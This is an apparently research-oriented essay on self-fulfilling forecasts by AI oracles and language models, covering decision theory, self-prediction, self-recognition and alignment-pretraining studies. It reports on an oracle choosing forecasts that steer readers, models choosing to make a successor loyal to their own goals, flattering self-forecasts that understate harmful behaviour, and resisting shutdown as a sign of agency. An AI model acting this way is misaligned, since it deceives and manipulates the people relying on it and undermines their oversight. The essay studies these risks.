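### Lonely causal decision theory

A causal oracle still takes account of how its readers react, so it could choose among self-fulfilling forecasts of a bank run. An agent using "lonely" causal decision theory ignores this influence too. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* introduced the theory to stop AI systems from deceiving people. In its diagram of causes and effects, the agent cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to any other decision. It can still expect to move a chair, but not to change anyone's mind. Since deceiving someone means influencing what they do, the agent has no reason to try.

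Hudson and Treutlein say that an oracle that follows lonely causal decision theory is equivalent to a consequence-blind one. The causal part makes the oracle ignore what its answer reveals about similar models, and the lonely part makes it ignore how its answer affects other agents.

In the bank-run example, a lonely oracle treats the depositors' decisions as unaffected by the forecast it is about to give, but it still has to predict those decisions. If it does this by averaging over the forecasts it might give, it needs a prior over its own answers, as does a model that cuts off the recursion. In that case, its answer still depends on a forecast of itself, even though it no longer picks the answer that suits it best.

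The theory also prevents an agent from making plans with several steps, because the agent's own later decisions count as other decisions and the theory cuts the links to them. This might not matter for an oracle that gives one short answer, but it would for a system that works through a long problem. The theory's effect also depends on what the oracle counts as an agent. Hudson and Treutlein's equivalence result relies on the assumption that a forecast can affect the world only through other agents. If an oracle did not count an automated trading program as an agent, it would still take account of its own influence on that program.

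All this assumes that a predictor has a decision theory, which Hubinger and colleagues doubt. A decision theory ranks options by how well they serve some aim, and a predictor might not rank its answers at all. Hudson and Treutlein describe such a predictor, which just reports the probabilities it has estimated. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the predictor announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. A predictor that maximised its expected score would choose 80%, the more confident forecast. One that just reported its estimates would not rank either forecast above the other, so it would need some other way to choose.

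They think training might well produce the honest reporter because it is simpler. Both kinds of predictor have to estimate the probabilities, but the maximiser also has to work out what to report. This extra step never improves its score during training.

But an honest reporter would still face a problem in the two-market example, because to estimate the chance of a crash, it has to estimate what a system like itself will say. That is a factual question, and the predictor's own behaviour is ordinary evidence about the answer. The presence of similar models can therefore lead a predictor back to self-prediction whether or not it follows any decision theory. An evidential decision theory also gives it a reason to prefer "crash".

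### Predicting a choice while making it

The causal reasoner in the market example had to estimate its own answer while working out what to answer. Some philosophers think this is impossible, or at least irrational, for people. They hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person deciding what to do can't at the same time assign probabilities to what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are among the best-known defenders of this view. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi maintains that nobody can coherently do both at once.

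*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) critically examines an argument from betting that you can't assign probabilities to your own choices. If you pay $90 for a bet that returns $100 if a certain horse wins, you presumably think the horse has at least a 90% chance. Now suppose the bet returns $100 if you order white wine with dinner, and you would enjoy red about a dollar's worth more. You would take the bet and order white, even if you had been almost certain to order red. Your willingness to bet depends on the $10 profit and how much you like each wine, not on how likely you thought you were to order white. The argument concludes that if probabilities are tied to betting rates, you don't have a probability for your own choice.

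A scoring rule is also a kind of bet, which is why the worker paid to forecast her own photograph changed her plans. A model scored on forecasting its own next word is also betting on an outcome it can change. Its score can't measure how likely the word was before the forecast, because the forecast itself sets the probability.

Levi and Spohn hold that a system can't have probabilities for its own choices while it deliberates over them. If they are right, a language model doesn't deliberate over the next fragment of text it produces, because it has a probability for that fragment. Their thesis doesn't rule out deliberation over the whole answer, though. A model may write several pages of reasoning before it answers "crash" or "calm", and it doesn't compute a probability for its final answer at the start.

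Rabinowicz disputes the arguments for the thesis and doubts that it would matter as much to decision theory and game theory as its supporters think. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists James Joyce and Alan Hájek as two others who think that people can assign probabilities to actions they are still considering. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek asks why someone deciding between red and white wine couldn't also have a view about which she will pick. He answers arguments based on agency, on betting and on decision theory itself, and suggests several theoretical uses for such probabilities. If these critics are right, the causal reasoner can estimate its own answer. But the reassurance then disappears, because a model could have a probability for every word and still be choosing among them.

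Evidential reasoning seems to require a predictor to have some doubt about its own answer. To learn what saying "crash" would be evidence for, the predictor can look at the cases in which it says "crash" and estimate how often the other predictor does too. If it is already certain that it will say "calm", there are no such cases, and the usual formula for a conditional probability divides zero by zero. It would then need another way to define the comparison.

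In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about evidence, that people deciding what to do shouldn't take into account predictions of what they are likely to do. She agrees with Hájek that some arguments for the thesis fail, but says he overlooks its most plausible version and a real puzzle behind it. For example, someone who has broken every previous diet has good evidence that she will break the next one. If she treats that as settled, she has little reason to start. Similarly, a causal predictor that has always said "calm" in the market example has good evidence that its twin will say "calm", and so a reason to say it again. Its past answers lead it to repeat "calm" without anyone having judged that "calm" was the better answer.

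Liu and Price argue in *Heart of DARCness* that the thesis has a valid core and that differences in terminology explain some of the apparent disagreement. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers the related claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even if the agent uses no randomness and the predictor knows everything about it. This claim is easiest to accept when the agent hears the forecast and can defy it, like the drivers for whom no single traffic forecast was right.

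J. David Velleman's view that an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief fits self-prediction most closely. When you decide to order red wine, you come to believe that you will, and that belief helps cause you to order it. Before deciding, you could have correctly believed either that you would order red or that you would order white, so the evidence didn't determine which to believe. A model is in the same situation when every forecast it could make of its next word is a fixed point.

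If Velleman is right, forecasting one's own output and deciding on it can be the same act. But in his account, people make their forecasts true partly because they want to understand what they are doing. When a language model forecasts its own word, the sampling program makes the forecast true whether or not the model wants anything. The model's forecast is self-fulfilling like an intention, but it may lack the motive. A predictor that sought a low score on its own output would come closer to intending that output, because it would have a reason to do what it predicted.

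### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Caspar Oesterheld and other researchers published a set of questions about such problems in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the set, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the theories, for example by asking what causal decision theory would recommend. Random guessing gets 40% of those 407 right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view and have no agreed answer.

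The original study found that models that understood the theories better also tended to agree with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in newer models, and that both understanding and agreement with the evidential answer increase when a model uses more computation on each question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 answers 98% of the knowledge questions correctly, so understanding is no longer much of a limit.

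Functional and evidential decision theory usually agree on this test, so the models may be drawn to the functional kind instead. Anthropic examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that this matched the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the two differed, and it gave the functional answer 10 times. One of these cases was the blackmail letter, where Mythos 5 refused to pay the blackmailer. It recognised the puzzle and the paper it came from, so its answer may partly reflect what it had read. Anthropic notes that the model may also have suspected that it was being tested.

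Functional decision theory explains less about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Cooper looked at the questions on which the model didn't fully agree with the evidential answer, and set aside those that also test something else. Cooper thinks functional and evidential decision theory recommend the same answer to 13 of the remaining 17. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example of a question that tests something else, which asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her AI agent will learn to follow causal rather than evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 said "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer, but it may have thought that the assistant had no duty to warn her.

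The models' answers may also come from their training data. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal check in which all the major models took only box B. One explanation it offers is that this answer is common among people who write about decision theory online, such as on the LessWrong forum.

### What models do when they meet a similar player

Other studies have tested behaviour, usually in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains two points and the other loses one. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so causal decision theory recommends it even against an exact copy. If a player thinks the other will copy its choice with probability b and otherwise defect, cooperating is worth b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 points on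 average and defecting is worth nothing. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate if b is more than 50%.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar they were to the other player, and sampled ten decisions at each score. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

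The models' written reasoning mostly matched these choices. Some models, including GPT-5.4 mini, treated the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even when told that the similarity was 100%. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it in their calculations. The models nearly always appealed to their own payoff and hardly ever to the common good, so simple kindness doesn't seem to explain the cooperation.

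However, many of the models didn't check whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which has no bearing on how the other player will act. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. When the models read each other's reasoning on a set of very hard exam questions, they also rated themselves as much more similar than their answers were. A predictor that made the same mistakes in the market example could be confident without good reason that the other predictor would say "crash".

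Training can move models toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played the dilemma above against copies of itself. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each one by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than the group. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores 0.47 and each defector scores 1.6. Training therefore favours defection, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. This happens because the scoring treats the other 15 answers as fixed, so what an answer reveals about them doesn't affect its score.

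After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way. The researchers warn that they designed the set-up to produce this effect with little compute, and that nobody knows how large it would be in ordinary training.

In the market example, by contrast, the same procedure would reinforce "crash" if more than about 70% of the other answers were "crash", and "calm" otherwise. The causal reasoner follows the same rule, but uses its estimate of how likely the other predictor is to answer "crash" instead of the group's current answers. This training would remove the evidential reasoner's preference for "crash", but entrench whichever answer the model already favoured.

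### Why stated views need not govern forecasts

In all of these tests, a model either says what someone should do or plays a game. It never has to forecast an event that depends on a similar model's forecast, which is the case that matters for a predictor. A language model can write a good argument for taking one box or both in Newcomb's problem, depending on whose argument it is continuing. If the predictive picture is right, even the model's own stated view is a forecast of what the Assistant character would say. The probabilities behind that forecast may not follow the theory that the character defends.

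Pretraining doesn't make a model's statements about Newcomb's problem match its own reasoning, since evidential and causal reasoners can learn equally well to repeat whatever the training text says about the problem.

Stated views also change with the wording of the question. After training, Kimi answered "yes" in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same situation, it answered "no" every time, and usually concluded after some reasoning that cooperation is rational. Still, behaviour and stated views are partly linked, since the training rewarded only Kimi's moves in a game but also shifted its opinions on decision theory. The researchers didn't test whether its forecasts of other models shifted too.

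## Do present language models forecast themselves?

A chatbot can be wrong about whether it would pick tea or coffee if someone offered it the choice in a new conversation, and anyone can check by starting one. But if someone asks which of the two words it is about to say, either answer will be right, because saying the word makes the prediction true.

Most experiments on what language models know about themselves concern a different run of the model, whereas the worry that a predictor might choose the outcome it predicts is about the answer the model is producing now. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, gives a criterion that separates the two cases. The state that a model reports must exist independently of the report, and reporting it must not create or change it. Geiping found that models could be trained to report facts about their own processing that meet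 this criterion, such as the probability they had given to the next word at an earlier point in the conversation. If a model makes a forecast by saying "tea" or "coffee", the probability that it says "tea" doesn't meet the criterion, because that probability isn't independent of the report.

### Forecasting another run

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict features of their response to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character, and checked the predictions against separate runs. It never asked for the whole response. If it had, a model could have ignored the hypothetical and answered the prompt, which would have been correct without any forecasting.

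At first, the models forecast their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o to forecast Llama's behaviour, each on 30,000 examples of the same kind. On new sets of prompts, Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had not been trained to forecast the new behaviour.

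Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would answer and then derives the requested property from that answer. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage over another model in forecasting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

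Critics of this work found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model adds nothing more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves best because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts, but doesn't take this as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. The distinction hardly matters for the two predictors that forecast each other's markets, because if similarity is what helps, a model can forecast its near copies about as well as itself.

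Later results on models not trained to forecast themselves conflict. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to forecast a given word among the first ten of their reply, and the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. On average, they forecast themselves better than other models forecast them. GPT-5.2's forecasts of the choice it would make after reasoning were also closer to that choice than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. But in another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a forecast made the model's internal attention spread more widely over the dilemma. The request may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, which would improve its forecast even if it had no knowledge of itself.

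In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 model configurations did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule while using tools. They then asked each model to forecast its own rates. To control for general knowledge about AI, they separately asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the correlation between the forecasts and the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

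| What the model saw | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own forecasts did. The largest models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at forecasting themselves than smaller ones. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the forecasts more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI agent.

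Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the trained model partly describes how it behaved before the training. A developer who kept retraining on fresh records would face the same problem as the newspaper that kept correcting its forecast of a bank run.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models on a more varied task. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, edited the prompts, and measured what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Using many such edits to two other models' own conversations, the researchers trained those models to say whether each edit would change their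 answer. The training carried over to new conversations and to a different kind of test, in which the prompt contained a hint about the answer.

The trained models forecast their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each forecast the other's behaviour as well as the other did. The models had learned how such systems behave, and the researchers found no sign that they could also use information unavailable to an outsider.

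*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in studies of how well models report their internal states. In some of these studies, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt did at least as well as the model.

In all of these tests, a separate run or an independent measurement determines the right answer, and slanting a forecast makes it less accurate. The tests measure an ability that a predictor would need to reason about its copies, but they can't show how it would choose among several correct answers.

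### Recognising its own text

Whether a model wrote a given passage is also a question of fact, and it matters here because Hubinger and colleagues expected self-prediction to begin when a model recognises its own work and continues it as itself. *Taken out of context* (2023) gave a reason why models might learn to do this. If the training data include text by similar models, a model may predict that text more easily by using information about itself.

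Studies that ask models directly to recognise their own writing have reached opposite conclusions. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether a text was theirs, partly because they rarely said yes, and did little better than chance at naming which of ten models had written it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across a range of tasks, while the base version, which had only been pretrained, did poorly.

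*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) offers a partial explanation. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave a probability of 85–88% that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and nearly zero for summaries by people. The probability was 89% for summaries it had written in the role of a librarian, but only 5% for those it had written as a pirate. It also attributed its base version's summaries to itself. The model seems to recognise the style of its usual character, the Assistant, rather than identify which system wrote the text. It could therefore treat someone else's text as its own if the style were similar enough.

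A model's predictions can also show that it recognizes its own text, even when it doesn't report this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty about every next word as it read all the answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. This advantage was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama was no more certain about its chat version's answers than about the other models' answers.

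The chat version of Llama could also report when someone else had written the start of its reply. The researchers asked it to think of a food, began its reply with "Haggis is", and later asked whether anyone had supplied the opening. Across five topics, it gave a probability of 56–99% that someone had. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a question about haggis, and the probability dropped almost to zero. This suggests that the model compares the text with what it was going to say.

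### Forecasting the answer while writing it

The measurements of uncertainty come closest to the examples in which a model sets the chance of its own next word. They fit the incentive to be predictable described earlier, but that incentive isn't needed to explain them. G. and Lindsey tracked the model OLMo-3 32B through its training and found that the effect appeared after fine-tuning on fixed examples, before any reinforcement learning. That fine-tuning couldn't have rewarded the model for making its own later words easier to predict.

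They suggest that the certainty may reinforce itself. Base Llama's uncertainty stayed roughly level over a long text when the program drew words at the model's probabilities. When the program sharpened those probabilities with a lower temperature, the text contained fewer surprises than the model had forecast, and the model became more and more certain. With a higher temperature, it became less certain. This resembles the earlier example in which a model keeps correcting its forecast to match a sharpened draw, except that it happens within one text and without retraining. A good predictor would react the same way to text by a very predictable stranger, so the effect doesn't depend on the model identifying itself as the author.

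Chat models also settle on answers to questions that have no right answer. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times each to think of a food, a sport, a philosopher and five other subjects, and to explain why its choice was interesting. For every subject, the chat version gave its most common answer more often than the base version gave its own. The haggis experiment suggests that the model represents its topic before it writes the first word. Something has therefore picked one of many possible answers, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it picked haggis or hockey because of the effects that answer would have.

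In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to reply "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply "1" 45% of the time, it did so in 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models they tested nearly always replied "0" when the requested share of "1"s was below 50% and "1" when it was above. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum barely changed this. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap between the information models have about a distribution and the answers they produce.

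These tests concern the answer the model is giving now, but the prompt sets the target, so the model cannot choose it. They show that a percentage stated in words is different from the probability with which the model says a word. That probability determines how often the model says the word, while a stated percentage can only influence the model through the text. If a model reacted to its own announced percentage as these models reacted to the prompt's, it would say "1" about 2% of the time after announcing 45%. Announcements near 0% and 100% would come true, but almost all those in between would not.

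When Yang and Zhang asked models for two answers in one reply, the second often compensated for the first. For a requested figure of 49%, models usually answered "0" and then "1". They took their first answer into account, but only to get closer to a target that someone else had set.

### Expectations about AI characters

A model's behaviour can also depend on what people have written about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (text fragments). One trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

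The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not the second.

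| Text the model learned from | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model had a weaker preference. The rise also didn't carry over to other situations. The fall to 9% and 6% is much stronger evidence that a model bases its behavior on descriptions of AI.

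All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. However, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made it easier for fine-tuning to correct the bad behaviour. When they added documents about misaligned AI only late in pretraining, the harm lasted.

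Tice and colleagues call these effects self-fulfilling, but the forecasters are the people who wrote the documents. They expect AI to behave in a certain way and write this down, and a model trained on the text behaves more that way. The model only has to estimate what an AI assistant would do. It doesn't have to take its own answer into account, identify who will read it, or search for a forecast that stays true once announced. Nobody acted on the model's answers in the tests.

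The two mechanisms could still interact. In the market example, a causal reasoner's answer depended on its first guess about what a system like itself would say, and changing that guess from 60% to 80% changed the answer from "calm" to "crash". Stories about AI are an obvious source for such a guess. Developers could therefore influence how a predictor answers a self-referential question by changing what it reads, though it could still answer in more than one way.

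### A character that its answers help to define

On one view, a chatbot is still a predictor, and the Assistant is the character it predicts. G. and Lindsey trace this view to essays and papers from 2022 onwards that describe a pretrained model as a simulator, able to produce any of the characters in its training text without being any of them. Fine-tuning then makes one character the default. Anthropic's account of personas, mentioned earlier, describes its assistants similarly.

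In the 2025 essay "the void", the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that developers asked models to predict an AI assistant when no such assistant existed, so the training text contained little about what it would be like. A model can draw on a great deal of writing by physicists to predict what a physicist would say about gravity, but it has to make something up to predict what the Assistant would say about its favourite food, or whether it minds being shut down.

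What the model makes up then becomes part of the character. Within a conversation, the model reads its earlier answer and stays consistent with it. Across conversations, people publish the answers, and later models learn from them what AI assistants are like. In both cases, several different answers could have become true of the character, as with the forecasts that come true once announced. This is probably the most common form of self-prediction in present models, and it can happen in conversations that never mention probabilities or markets.

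Self-forecasting needn't be dangerous. Developers can write down much of what the character should be like, and *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a fairly small amount of text can change a model's expectations considerably. But something else will fill any gap they leave, and the experiments on self-recognition suggest that a chat model treats the Assistant's words as its own more readily than any other character's.

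### Is a fine-tuned model still a predictor?

The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has turned the model into an agent, so it no longer computes a prediction of what the Assistant would say. G. and Lindsey make a cautious version of this argument. Training after pretraining applies mostly to the Assistant's words, and developers may select those words because they complete a task or please a rater rather than because they are likely. A model trained this way could benefit from recognising its own actions and planning around them. They interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character towards being one.

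The evidence that the model changed is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning produced self-recognition only in text marked as the Assistant's. The next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, extended it to unmarked text, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then strengthened it. Neither of the first two stages gave the model feedback on the consequences of its own words. G. and Lindsey also used fairly old models and simple prompts, and they leave open whether more reinforcement learning would produce something qualitatively different.

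Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of this question in 2023: is reinforcement learning from human feedback just another way of setting a condition on the pretrained model? In one common form, there is a mathematical reason to think so. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a response x, and let r(x) be the reward for it. Training seeks a high reward but charges the model for moving away from π₀, at a rate β. The probabilities that strike the best balance are

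π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the strength of the evidence. Suppose that 10% of the pretrained model's responses are helpful, that helpful responses earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and that β is 0.25. The exponential is then about 55 for helpful responses and 1 for the rest, so 86% of the trained model's responses would be helpful. Giving the pretrained model evidence that is about 55 times as likely to come from a helpful author as from an unhelpful one would have the same effect.

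The formula describes perfect training, which real training may not achieve. If developers remove the penalty for departing from the model's original predictions, nothing in training keeps the model close to them. The formula also implies that two responses with the same reward should keep the original ratio of their probabilities. Yet chat models name the same food far more often than base models do, although raters presumably don't care which food it is. This suggests a departure from the formula but doesn't prove one, because a single character may have one favourite food where many internet authors have different ones.

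Even a perfect match with the formula wouldn't settle whether the model chooses. Suppose the reward for a forecast depends on whether it comes true after people have read it. Training then conditions the model on its forecast having scored well, which in the bank-run example favours announcing that a run is certain. The model would fit the formula for a conditioned predictor and still steer its readers, so the two views are less opposed than they first appear.

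Hubinger and colleagues proposed some tests. Researchers could look for a prompt that makes the pretrained model behave like the fine-tuned one, or see how easily further training restores the original predictions. They could also count signs of agency, such as wanting money or resisting shutdown, but a predictor will show these signs too if it is predicting an agent. One commenter on the proposal suggested looking instead for answers that depart from good prediction in ways that consistently serve some goal. This test is better for most questions, but it fails for pure self-prediction because every answer is then a good prediction.

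The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives the predictive view some support, since expectations from pretraining remained visible after fine-tuning. But their fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the kind of training that critics of the predictive view have in mind.

### The missing experiment

Hubinger and colleagues also described a direct test of this worry. Researchers would ask a model to predict something complicated, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would ask twice, first telling the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when told they will follow its forecast, it may be choosing forecasts that are easy to make come true.

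A chat model might also suggest a simple experiment because it is trying to be helpful. A cleaner version would ask for a probability and give the model two equally honest forecasts to choose from. Suppose an operator controls a lamp that has a 30% chance of coming on if nobody reads the model's forecast. If the operator reads a forecast below 50%, the chance becomes 40%, and if the operator reads a forecast of 50% or more, it becomes 95%. The self-consistent forecasts are therefore 40% and 95%. A second version swaps "on" and "off", so the lamp has a 70% chance of coming on without a forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 60% and 5%.

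| How the model settles on a forecast | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| It starts from the chance without a forecast and works out the reaction | 40% | 60% |
| It prefers the more predictable outcome | 95% | 5% |
| It tends to give high numbers | 95% | 60% |

The researchers could then connect the lamp to something that matters, such as a donation, and see whether the forecasts change. They would have to ask explicitly for an honest forecast, because chat models are already known to avoid words that they predict will cause harm. Running the test on base models and after each stage of fine-tuning would show where any preference came from.

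The experiments described above test whether a model can forecast a separate run, recognise a text or hit a target set by somebody else. None of them requires a model to pick between two honest forecasts that would each come true. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although it would need little more than a few hundred prompts and a lamp controlled by the model's forecast.
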